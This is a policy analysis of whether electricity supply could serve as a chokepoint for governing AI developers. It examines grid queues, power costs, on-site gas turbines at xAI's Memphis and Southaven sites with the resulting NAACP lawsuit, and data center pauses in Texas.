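The queues also contain many projects that will never be built. Joining costs little, so developers apply before they have customers, or apply in several places for the same project. Of the requests made since 2000, 72% were withdrawn. In Texas, connection requests from large users totaled 63 GW in December 2024 and about 226 GW a year later, according to Generate Capital's *December 2025 Newsletter* (2025). The highest demand the Texas grid had ever met was 85.9 GW. Projects that are never built still delay the others, because each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat its studies of the projects behind it.

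American regulators told grid operators to process applicants in order because they feared that utilities would favour their own plants. Three large operators, including PJM, have since proposed using an administrative score to let the most useful power projects go first. If they scored data centers too, somebody would decide which AI companies had to wait, and grid connection would start to look like a chokepoint. Works in Progress argues for auctioning the faster places in the queue instead. An auction might well be more efficient, but it would give priority to whoever had the most money, so it would not restrain a rich AI company.

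### Epoch AI's reply

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 article by Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In a July 2026 guide, Ostrovsky similarly answers "Probably" to the question of whether American power generation will keep up with data centers. Generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, and inflation-adjusted electricity prices have barely changed since the early 2000s. The industry therefore had no reason to grow, and may still be able to.

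Both sides cite xAI in Memphis. CSIS takes the rented generators as a sign of how scarce power is, since a company would not otherwise pay so much for it. Ostrovsky points out that xAI got a 140 MW data center running in 122 days. Both readings are fair, but neither shows whether many companies could do the same thing at once, for tens of gigawatts.

### What power costs compared with chips

Ostrovsky's argument depends on electricity being cheap relative to hardware. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh, which costs about $700 million at $80 per megawatt-hour.

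Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives 2025 prices for a 10 GW cluster of about $15 billion per gigawatt for the servers and $9 billion per gigawatt for the buildings. OpenAI's 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is more expensive, at well over $40 billion according to Works in Progress, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. The table spreads the cost of chips over five years and that of buildings over fifteen. It assumes that Abilene's spending is split between the two in the same proportion as in Epoch AI's cluster, and it leaves out interest, staff and repairs.

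| Yearly cost of a 1 GW site ($ billion) | At Epoch AI's prices | At Abilene's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Buildings | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Electricity at $80 per MWh | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **4.3** | **5.7** |
| Total if the power price doubles | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Increase | 16% | 12% |

Electricity would be an even smaller share of costs if interest were included. A tax or tariff that doubled the price of power would therefore raise costs by roughly an eighth to a sixth. Some developers would buy more efficient chips or move to a cheaper state. Few would give up, since the fastest-growing AI company's revenue has been rising roughly tenfold a year, according to Ostrovsky. In February 2026, one AI developer volunteered to cover the price increases that its data centers cause for other customers. Willison, in *Covering electricity price increases*, wanted energy experts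 to check whether the pledge would work as claimed, but a company that worried much about its power bill probably would not have made it.

Delay is far more expensive. If the servers and buildings are ready but the power comes a year late, the developer loses a year of their useful life, worth $3.6 billion at Epoch AI's prices, plus whatever its customers would have paid. To cost $3.6 billion a year, a tax would have to add about $410 to each megawatt-hour, five times the assumed price of the power. A developer can avoid part of the loss by ordering chips only once it is sure of the power, but it still loses the year of business. If the wait is seven years, chips bought at the start would be past the end of their assumed life before anyone switched them on.

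This explains why developers pay so much for generators. It also means a government could influence them much more by withholding power than by taxing it, as long as the developers had no other source.

### On-site gas

Gas is the substitute companies have used at scale. It can be very fast, as the 122 days in Memphis show, but the speed comes from small machines that a company can rent or bring in by road. Large, efficient turbines have a long waiting list. CSIS reported in 2025 that GE, Mitsubishi and Siemens had orders stretching past 2028, and that a new plant with turbines ordered then would be unlikely to open before 2030.

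Fuel also limits on-site generation, because a site generating several gigawatts needs a major gas pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Most developers treat their own turbines as a stopgap until they can connect to the grid, because grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable. Still, Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power.

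The national outlook is better than the waiting list suggests. Official data show nearly 30 GW of new gas plants on the way by 2030, and a broader survey by S&P finds more than 70 GW. The industry built over 220 GW between 2001 and 2005. Manufacturers can presumably expand again if they believe the demand will last, but they have reason to hesitate. Lovins (2025) warns that the country could overspend by hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and power plants, and recalls the coal industry's 1999 claim that information technology would need half of America's electricity by 2020. McKinsey's *Powering AI*, however, considers overbuilding unlikely.

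### Solar with batteries

Solar panels don't need turbines or a pipeline, and American companies installed a record 30 GW in 2024. But a data center runs all night, and batteries typically run down after a few hours.

A company could buy enough batteries to run a site on solar power overnight. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, a 1 GW site needs at least 4 GW of panels, plus about 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries to last a 14-hour night. At assumed prices of $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, these would cost $6.8 billion. Spread over twenty years, that is $340 million a year before interest and replacement batteries, compared with $700 million a year for grid power. But the site would still need gas or the grid in cloudy weeks and probably for much of the winter.

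Size is the harder problem. One such site would need more than an eighth of the solar panels the United States installed in 2024, and at 2.5 hectares per megawatt it would cover about 100 square kilometres. A company can find that much land in West Texas, but not in Northern Virginia, where CSIS expects data centers to keep growing because of the region's internet links. A solar-powered site would also be impossible to hide from satellites.

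### Flexible demand

Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of their equipment sits idle the rest of the time. In February 2025, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand American grids could serve if the new users agreed to cut back in those hours. They added a constant load to past demand and assumed the new users would reduce their consumption whenever the total exceeded the existing peaks. They then calculated how large the added load could be before the new users lost more than a set share of their yearly electricity.

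If that share is 0.25%, equal to about 22 hours of full consumption, the grids could take on 76 GW, and the average cut would last 1.7 hours. If it is 0.5%, they could take on roughly 100 GW, and the average cut would last 2.1 hours. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) values the data centers that 100 GW could supply at more than $2 trillion. All American AI data centers together might need that much power in 2030, if Ostrovsky's extrapolation of current trends is right.

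CSIS says the United States has no spare capacity and Duke finds at least 76 GW, but the two results are compatible. CSIS considers the peak hours and assumes data centers will want full power during them, while Duke assumes they will not. Much of the dispute about whether America is short of power therefore depends on whether AI companies can tolerate a few interruptions a year.

AI data centers can probably accept occasional power cuts. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* points out that a company can save a training run at a "checkpoint" and resume it later, and AI services already go down more often than would be acceptable at a traditional data center. Losing 0.25% of a year's use of a 1 GW site wastes around $9 million of hardware time, while waiting a year for power wastes $3.6 billion. Ostrovsky cautions that data centers would already be accepting cuts if it were easy. Many American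 grids also lack a quick way to connect customers who are willing to accept them.

The Duke estimate is about whether the country has enough generation, but a particular site may still lack the transmission lines it needs. The Information reported that Oracle's Larry Ellison talked of as many as 20 buildings in Abilene, but the grid operator could power only eight until new transmission lines were ready, which would take several years. Agreeing to cut back for 22 hours a year doesn't help if the line is too small for the site's demand during the rest of the year.

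Flexible demand gives the grid operator more control over a data center's power, even if the data center adopts it to escape such control. A data center that promises to cut its consumption on request needs equipment and procedures for doing so. The operator can use them only to keep the grid reliable, unless lawmakers decide otherwise.

### Training across several sites

The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, and Ostrovsky expects that training a leading model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade. No single location is likely to have that much to spare. Epoch AI's study of decentralized training therefore examines whether a company could spread one training run over many smaller sites.

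The design uses 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of capacity that usually sits idle. One plant in Maryland generates 2% of the electricity it could in a year. A data center next to each plant would use the idle capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre would connect the data centers in a ring.

The sites would use data parallelism. Each site has its own copy of the model, processes its share of a batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. The sites then combine these calculations and make the same changes to every copy. They have to do this after every batch, so slow communication could make the scheme unworkable.

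Epoch AI tests whether a ring of linked sites could train a very large hypothetical model, with 72 trillion parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. With 1.1 billion tokens in a batch, the training takes 1.8 million updates. Finishing in 100 days leaves about 4.8 seconds for each update, and Epoch AI wants communication to add no more than 5% to that, or roughly a quarter of a second. Light takes 0.024 seconds to travel around the ring. Sending the updates for all 72 trillion parameters over a link of 6 million gigabits per second brings the total to 0.22 seconds, just within the limit.

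Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $240 billion for the servers and buildings. Even in the worst case, with no computing during communication, the run would take five days longer.

Nobody has trained a model this way at close to that scale. Nvidia has tested a similar method between two data centers 1,000 km apart, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. Epoch AI doubts that these 23 plants would be available. Their capacity is idle only outside peak hours, so the data centers would have to cut back at the peaks, as in the Duke study. Companies much prefer one big campus, which is easier to run and has fewer connections that can fail. Epoch AI expects them to keep building single campuses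 where they can and to link several for the largest projects.

Spreading training across more sites makes each one less conspicuous, but a regulator can still ask who owns them. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that there may be more data centers to watch, but only around a dozen companies own the relevant ones.

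### Buying power and getting permission

American companies can probably use the four substitutes to get around a power shortage if they have money and some patience. But every substitute requires someone's permission, and companies can't overcome a refusal by spending more or waiting longer.

| Substitute | What a government could still refuse |
|---|---|
| On-site gas | Pollution permits and the pipeline |
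| Solar with batteries | Use of the land |
| Flexible demand | The grid connection itself |
| Several sites | Planning approval and power at each site |

Local governments already refuse data centers, and rich companies have not always been able to change their minds. Latitude Media's *As ChatGPT turns three, something is amiss at the AI energy nexus* cites a count by the firm Data Center Watch, which found that local officials had delayed or blocked at least 16 projects, worth $64 billion in total, by late 2025. Officials in Georgia, Illinois, Tennessee, Missouri and Idaho were also turning to moratoriums on new data centers. Residents objected mostly because of electricity bills, farmland and the environment. A refusal keeps a company from building on a site even when, as in these cases, it isn't meant to control AI.

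These refusals have had little effect nationally. At Epoch AI's prices, $64 billion would pay for about 3 GW of data centers including chips, or 7 GW of buildings alone, which is between 3 and 9% of the 80 GW that SemiAnalysis found in development. A company that one county turns away can go to another, and CSIS expects data center capacity to more than double in 29 states. Only the national government, or several of the big states acting together, could keep a data center from being built anywhere in the country, because a county or state can only keep it out of its own territory. Virginia and Texas alone should have about a third of American capacity by 2030.

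The US government currently supports building more data centers. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, calls on companies to build "vast AI infrastructure and the energy to power it". A later administration could decide to use permits to limit them, but it would also have to stop a company that was refused a permit from moving to a more permissive state, which would probably require new federal law.

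### Late projects and lost projects

The shortage has not stopped the industry from growing. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centers worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and that use by AI data centers grew even faster. Five large technology companies were planning to raise their investment by another 75% in 2026.

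Some individual data center projects run late. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America*, which makes an investor's case for owning utilities, describes capital and demand as ready while companies wait years for a grid connection. But a power shortage isn't the only possible cause of a delay. Announcing a data center is much easier than financing one, so a late project may lack funding.

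Abilene shows more clearly what a power shortage does. The developer expected to have all 1.2 GW ready by the middle of 2026. In April, according to Epoch AI, only 0.3 GW was operating. Epoch AI has since estimated the site's IT power at 824 MW, or about 1 to 1.2 GW with cooling and other overheads. The first eight buildings therefore seem to have started operating only a few months late, but the twelve further buildings that Ellison mentioned have to wait for transmission lines.

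Other projects run into trouble for reasons unrelated to the grid. Fermi, a company planning a huge campus in Texas that would generate its own power from gas, was short of customers. In December 2025 it lost a prospective tenant, along with a $150 million agreement to help pay for construction. Latitude Media's *The great electron race* reports that Fermi's shares fell 34% in a day.

So far the evidence favours Epoch AI's view of the largest sites. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a firm limit on electricity. Smaller companies may be having more trouble getting power, because they can't spend as much on generators, and data on the record-setting sites would not show this. CSIS's claim about unused chips could also be true for some cloud companies while the leaders keep growing.

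Even a delay matters in an industry that grows this fast. If every American project came a year late, the largest site at any time would have about 43% of the power it would otherwise have had. The largest site's power would still double every ten months, and growth would slow only if the delays kept getting longer. The effect on a single company would be greater. The record for compute doubles every seven months, so a developer held up for a year while its rivals went ahead would have less than a third of the leading site's compute. A government that could impose such a delay on one company would have real influence over it, even if the company always got its electricity eventually.

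## xAI in Memphis: generating power without waiting for the grid

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, avoided that kind of delay by bringing gas turbines to the Memphis area on trailers. Elon Musk founded it, his rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and it now calls itself SpaceXAI. Its two Colossus data centers are a good test of energy as a chokepoint. xAI started both without enough grid power and without air permits for its turbines, and many of its neighbours wanted it stopped.

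### Colossus 1

In June 2024, xAI began converting a former factory in southwest Memphis into a data center. It had at least 16 turbines there by 12 June, enough to generate 105 MW, according to Pallone (2026), a letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That is three-quarters of the 140 MW needed for the data center, which the company got running in 122 days.

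The number of turbines eventually reached 35. The Shelby County Health Department, which handles air permits in Memphis, said the turbines didn't need permits, though Pallone complains that the department never explained which exemption applied. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 of them, and the county issued it on 2 July. By the end of that summer, xAI was running the site on permitted turbines and grid power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal utility. This account comes from the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). xAI removed the other 20 turbines, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

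The unpermitted turbines had supplied power to the site for about a year by the time xAI received the permit. The NAACP had first threatened to sue only two weeks earlier.

### Colossus 2

xAI bought the site for Colossus 2, also in Memphis, in March 2025. The city's utility said in May that the two had discussed up to 1.1 GW of grid power, but that xAI had not made a final request. In July, an xAI subsidiary bought land about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, for a permanent gas plant of 1.2 GW. The data center is therefore in Tennessee, while officials in Mississippi decide on pollution permits for its power plant.

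The permanent plant needed a permit before construction could start, so xAI proposed to run temporary turbines in the meantime. It wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality on 25 July 2025 without saying how many turbines it would bring or how large they were. The department replied four days later that the turbines would be exempt as long as each one stayed on its trailer and left within twelve months. xAI began installing them on 1 August.

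The table combines figures from the NAACP and Pallone with the July count from *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant* (Hardiman, 2026).

| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 18 | 354 to 400 |
| January 2026 | 27 | 495 |
| 9 May 2026 | 57 | – |
| June 2026 | 60 | 1,445 |
| End of July 2026 | 69 | – |

Thirty of these arrived in the 46 days before 9 May. According to WIRED, xAI added some of them after the NAACP had sued. In total, xAI assembled 1,445 MW of generators in less than eleven months. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* argues that a data center takes a year to build but its energy infrastructure could take a decade, which may be true of big power stations and transmission lines.

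xAI gained some of that speed by exposing its neighbours to more pollution. In November 2025, only the smaller turbines had catalytic equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. Pallone says the whole fleet could emit about 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

### What outsiders could see

Neither xAI nor the Mississippi regulators announced the Southaven turbines. The NAACP documented them using aerial images and official emails obtained through public records requests. Photographs from October 2025 showed 18 turbines, and a thermal camera showed at least nine of them running. xAI later gave the court its own count. Residents have also brought a proposed class action over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

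This evidence is good enough to check a company's claims. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but the turbines in Southaven could supply at most half of that at the time. By June, the site had 1,445 MW of turbines, enough to cover its estimated demand. Epoch AI's estimate of about 850 MW of IT power implies between 1,020 and 1,275 MW for the whole site.

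The exemption deprived the authorities of advance notice. A permit applicant has to describe its machines before building, and the public can comment. In xAI's case, the department was still asking for details two weeks after the first turbines arrived, and the plan grew from 16 turbines to 69. None of these records showed what xAI was training, which is what a government worried about AI would most want to know.

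### The dispute over permits

The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a major source of air pollution, and the owner normally has to install the best available controls. States issue most of these permits under plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. Vehicles and other "mobile sources" come under different rules, and Mississippi put xAI's turbines in that category because they sat on flatbed trailers. The EPA contradicted this in a January 2026 rule, where it said it regulates even portable turbines as stationary sources and warned that exempting them could leave them with no emission standards.

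The federal government took xAI's side anyway. The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the turbines off until xAI had permits and pollution controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The Justice Department asked in June to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the NAACP was threatening the power supply for AI that supports military operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). A Pentagon official told the court that the military used a version of Grok for targeting and intelligence. Mississippi's governor also wrote to the judge, citing $20 billion of investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

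Judge Debra Brown refused to end the case. On 19 October she ruled that the government could join a citizens' suit but not dismiss it. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* quotes her as saying she did not consider the national security concerns relevant. On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion and found that the turbines were not mobile sources, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Neither ruling settled whether xAI must pay penalties or turn off any turbines, and the request for an injunction was still pending. On 30 November, Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, reported that the government was seeking permission to appeal.

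Mississippi has continued to accommodate xAI. It issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines in March 2026 and agreed in July on a plan for retiring the temporary ones. In August, the first temporary turbines reached their twelve-month limit, which was one of only two conditions on the exemption. Because the permanent turbines were late, the state let xAI run some of the temporary ones for another five months, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

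xAI has promised to remove all 69 by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). After the second ruling, the department said that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it.

### What xAI still depended on

xAI escaped the queue for grid power, but it still needed other people's goods and permission.

| Input | Who could refuse it | What happened |
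|---|---|---|
| Turbines | Manufacturers, rental companies and owners of used machines | xAI got its temporary turbines; the permanent ones are late |
| Gas | Pipeline companies, gas utilities and their regulators | No known refusal |
| Air permits | Shelby County, Mississippi, the EPA and the courts | The county and state issued permits or waived them; a judge rejected Mississippi's waiver but has not ordered a shutdown |
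| Land and construction | Local planners and the state water regulator | The state moved to fine xAI for building without water permits |
| Batteries | Tesla | No known refusal; Musk runs Tesla too |
| Grid power | The city utility and TVA | TVA supplied Colossus 1; xAI had made no final request for Colossus 2 by May 2025 |

Gas would be the hardest of these to replace. If the turbines convert 35% of the gas's energy into electricity, they burn about 9 million cubic metres a day at their full output of 1,445 MW. A road tanker carries liquefied gas equivalent to roughly 23,000 cubic metres, so xAI would need around 400 deliveries a day without a pipeline.

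Whoever controls the pipeline could therefore shut down the turbines almost immediately. But operators of US interstate pipelines generally have to offer capacity without discriminating between customers, so a government would probably need a new law or an emergency power to make one cut off an AI company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors that its data center growth depends on affordable gas, on turbines, and on regulations that permit large-scale gas generation.

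Batteries matter because the chips in a training run start and stop work together, so their demand for power can change faster than a turbine can adjust its output. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) reports simulations in which on-site gas generation and suitable batteries could run a data center reliably without the grid. SpaceX has paired its turbines with the first gigawatt-scale installation of Tesla's Megapack batteries, according to ekavc's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*.

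The dispute over construction shows how little a fine can do. In July 2026, Mississippi inspectors confirmed that xAI had started building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the water permits it had applied for. The maximum penalty is $25,000 a day, and the company told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. SpaceX takes in that much in less than four hours from its contract with another AI company, Anthropic, which pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

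### Whether turbine makers could be a chokepoint

Fuel may be available everywhere, but few firms make the machines a company needs to generate gigawatts quickly. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Power in Japan make most of the world's largest gas turbines. All three are in allied countries, as are the leading makers of chipmaking equipment. This gives supporters of energy controls a good answer to the claim that nobody dominates the supply of electricity.

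Waiting lists for turbines have grown since 2025, when orders already ran past 2028. Soha's *Cái khó ló cái khôn* (2026) reports that Mitsubishi Power is fully booked until 2031. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report that puts the wait for some large turbines at more than five years.

Large transformers are scarce too, and a site needs at least one to take power from a high-voltage line. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that a developer needs about 36 months to install the main transformer, and that grid power takes 48 to 60 months to arrive.

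A data center can open before its main transformer is in place. In Ghosh and colleagues' design, smaller on-site turbines or gas engines feed the data center's own 13.2-kilovolt network directly, so the site can start up after about 24 months. xAI did it much faster by using machines that already existed. Its first 27 turbines in Southaven produced roughly 16 to 35 MW each, and the NAACP believes that nine of them were versions the manufacturer no longer sells. Controlling every turbine factory would not let a government control used machines like these.

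Data center developers have a growing choice of equipment for generating their own power. Soha reports that xAI has installed eight generators of up to 50 MW each that the Missouri company ProEnergy built from the engines of retired airliners. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, ordered 13 of them. It also dropped a $1.25 billion deal to buy 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft startup that had begun selling power equipment. Other developers can use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. SpaceX has started making its own turbine blades, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

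None of this is expensive by the industry's standards. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* puts SpaceX's planned turbine purchases at $2.8 billion over three years. The company's capital spending on AI was $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. Musk has also spent around $1 billion on a company that owns one of the world's largest fleets of mobile turbines, according to Pallone, so xAI's rivals may find fewer to rent.

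There may not be enough substitutes for everyone. xAI's turbines averaged 24 MW in June, and it would take more than 3,300 turbines of that size to power the 80 GW of American data centers that could open by 2030. The supply of engines from retired airliners is also limited. A turbine shortage could therefore slow the rest of the industry while one rich company keeps building. A government trying to stop one reckless developer would need a constraint that stops that developer and lets the others continue.

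Turbines are also hard to withhold. An AI chip has little use outside a data center, whereas the same turbine can power a town, a factory or an oil field. Turbines last for decades, and their owners can resell them or, in the case of xAI's machines, tow them away. To keep turbines from one AI company, officials would have to vet many ordinary buyers and trace the machines already in use. They would also need governments on three continents to cooperate, since a manufacturer that refused an order could lose it to a competitor. Turbine controls would do little to restrain China, which has spare coal plants.

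### Stopping a running data center

Shelby County, the state of Mississippi and the EPA all had some authority over xAI's turbines, but none of them used it to shut down a data center. The most serious threat to Colossus 2 comes from a lawsuit over air pollution by the NAACP, a private organisation. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* pointed out before the rulings that a win for the NAACP would confirm that private groups can enforce the law even where a state agency has approved the turbines.

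Lawsuits like the NAACP's would be an erratic way to govern AI. The NAACP would have no case against a data center that ran on clean power, even if its AI were equally dangerous, and it would lose its grounds for asking to stop the turbines once xAI had the right permits.

It has also been slow. Fifteen months passed between the arrival of the first turbines in Southaven and the ruling that they were not mobile sources. At the recent growth rate, the compute of the world's largest site more than quadruples in that time.

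A Clean Air Act fine could be larger than the one for the water permits, reaching up to about €107,000 a day for each violation, according to TecnoAndroid. If a court counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, xAI could owe up to about €7.4 million a day. That is roughly a fifth of what Anthropic pays, so xAI might still prefer to keep running the turbines.

An injunction would be much more serious. If the judge ordered the temporary turbines off in December 2026 and the permanent plant wasn't ready until July 2027, Colossus 2 could lose much of its power for seven months, long enough for the record for compute to double. xAI could look for grid power or rent computing capacity elsewhere, but it could not bring in more trailer-mounted turbines, because the same ruling would cover them. Power can be a chokepoint for a company in xAI's position if somebody with authority blocks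 access to temporary turbines as well as the grid.

Governments may become less willing to restrict AI companies' power supply as those companies become more important to them. By the time the NAACP asked the court to turn off xAI's turbines, the Pentagon was using Grok in a war. The federal government, which had the most authority over xAI's pollution, went to court to protect the company's power supply.

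Restricting chips would have been a faster way for Washington to stop xAI from expanding than restricting its power supply. SpaceX says that it has no long-term contracts with its chip suppliers and buys all its GPUs by individual order. It hopes to make some of its own chips at a planned factory called Terafab, but warns that the project may fail. Export controls do not cover sales to an American company in Tennessee, so the government would need new authority to block those orders. Blocking them would still leave the chips already in Memphis running until someone cut the power.

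## Texas and Ireland: governments that restrict power and sites

The officials with authority over xAI's turbines mostly let the company carry on. Texas and Ireland have been stricter. Both in effect stopped connecting new data centers to their grids for a time, and both now set conditions on connections. They did this to protect household bills, water supplies and grid reliability, not to restrain AI. Their experience still shows what a government can get from the industry by withholding power.

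### Who decides on a connection

In most of the United States, no single authority decides whether a data center gets grid power. A local utility, supervised by a state commission, makes the connection. A regional operator plans the transmission network, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the regional operators. The federal government has been trying to expand its role. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider rules for connecting large users (Heidari, *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System*, 2026). In June 2026, FERC ordered all six regional operators under its jurisdiction to defend their existing terms or propose new ones.

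The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, has also created a mandatory registration category for large computing loads. It acted after more than a gigawatt of data centers dropped off the grid within seconds, but an AI regulator could use such a register too.

The main Texas grid has few links to other states, which keeps it largely outside FERC's authority. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid, and the state's Public Utility Commission oversees ERCOT. The governor appoints the commissioners and so has unusual influence over who gets connected. Ireland's system is simpler still, because one regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), sets the connection rules for the whole country.

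### Senate Bill 6

The Texas legislature passed *S.B. No. 6*, its law on large electricity users, in 2025, by 31 votes to none in the Senate and 103 to 25 in the House. The law covers any new or expanded connection that would raise a single site's total demand above 75 MW, and the commission can lower that threshold. A site at the threshold would have 50 to 62 MW for computing after cooling and other overheads. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, that is enough for 62,000 to 78,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the largest AI site in the world had in September 2024.

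A developer whose project is above the threshold must show that it controls the land, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and commit money to the transmission lines it needs. It must also describe its backup generators and tell the utility about any similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead it to change or drop this one. The utility can share the information about those other requests only with the commission and ERCOT, which must keep it confidential. The law does not require developers to reveal which chips they will install, what they will run on them or who their customers are.

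The law also provides three ways to reduce a large site's demand.

| When | What the site does | Sites covered |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT has used nearly all its other reserves | Switches to its backup generators or cuts its demand | Sites above the threshold whose backup can meet at least half of their demand |
| ERCOT orders blackouts to save the grid | Loses some or all of its grid supply | Sites connected to the transmission network after 2025, except critical industry and gas facilities |
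| ERCOT expects an emergency and gives at least 24 hours' notice | Cuts its demand until the emergency is over, in return for payment | Volunteers of at least 75 MW |

None of these powers outlasts the emergency. ERCOT could not use them to hold back a company whose AI it considered dangerous.

Senate Bill 6 also restricts connecting a data center directly to an existing power plant, which is one way to avoid the queue. ERCOT has 120 days to study such an arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. If the commission does not act in that time, the arrangement goes ahead. The restriction does not apply when a developer builds a new power plant together with the data center.

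### The 2026 pause

By the summer of 2026, large users had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, more than double the total in December 2025 and over five times the grid's record supply. Data centers accounted for about 90% of the requests. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit the projects and to connect no new data centers until the audit was finished, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", the study to determine how much power each project in the first group could have.

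Abbott needed only a letter to order an audit of the data center projects waiting to connect to the Texas grid. He wanted to know who owned and controlled each project, how they were financing it, how much power and water it would use, and whether it would generate electricity on site. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reported that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to answer.

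The order had large gaps. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that the order might not apply in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, which include El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, or to sites that made all their own power and never connected to ERCOT. Later that month, KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers could face delays but many other projects could continue.

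The exemption for self-powered sites made sense for Abbott's purposes, since a data center that never uses the grid cannot overload it. The same exemption would be a mistake for a government worried about AI, because a grid operator can't later switch off a site that is off the grid.

On 21 September, Abbott went further and told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data center projects. On-site gas turbines, the main substitute for grid power, need air permits, so the state was now withholding both sources of power. Nobody had managed to do that in Memphis.

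Enforcement was patchy. Two campaign groups reported that the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects within days of the order (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Abbott's press secretary replied that the agency had approved no permits. The groups also noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency eventually shut down its electronic filing system and made applicants submit on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

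Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and the agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, after an eight-week freeze. SpaceX, which owns xAI, appears to have received the first permit after the freeze, for a $24 billion data center at its Starbase site, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. ERCOT had not yet finished the audit on which the freeze on grid connections depended, and was aiming to finish it on 10 December. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own moratorium once she takes office on 19 January, to last until legislators pass stricter rules.

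The pause probably had little effect on how much AI computing Texas had in 2026. Oracle had six of Abilene's eight buildings in September, with 618 MW of power by Epoch AI's estimate, and Epoch AI thinks the other two started up around 1 November. If so, the campus added about 200 MW in the middle of the freeze, enough for 250,000 H100-equivalents. It could do this because it already had its approvals. A freeze on approvals affects data centers that would open a year or two later, and it would have to last much longer than four months to noticeably reduce computing capacity.

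### What Texas learned

The audit itself went better. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects answered a survey of more than 250 questions. Texas had previously struggled to find out how much water data centers use. ERCOT then asked the developers of over 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers. By 3 December, six had indicated they might agree.

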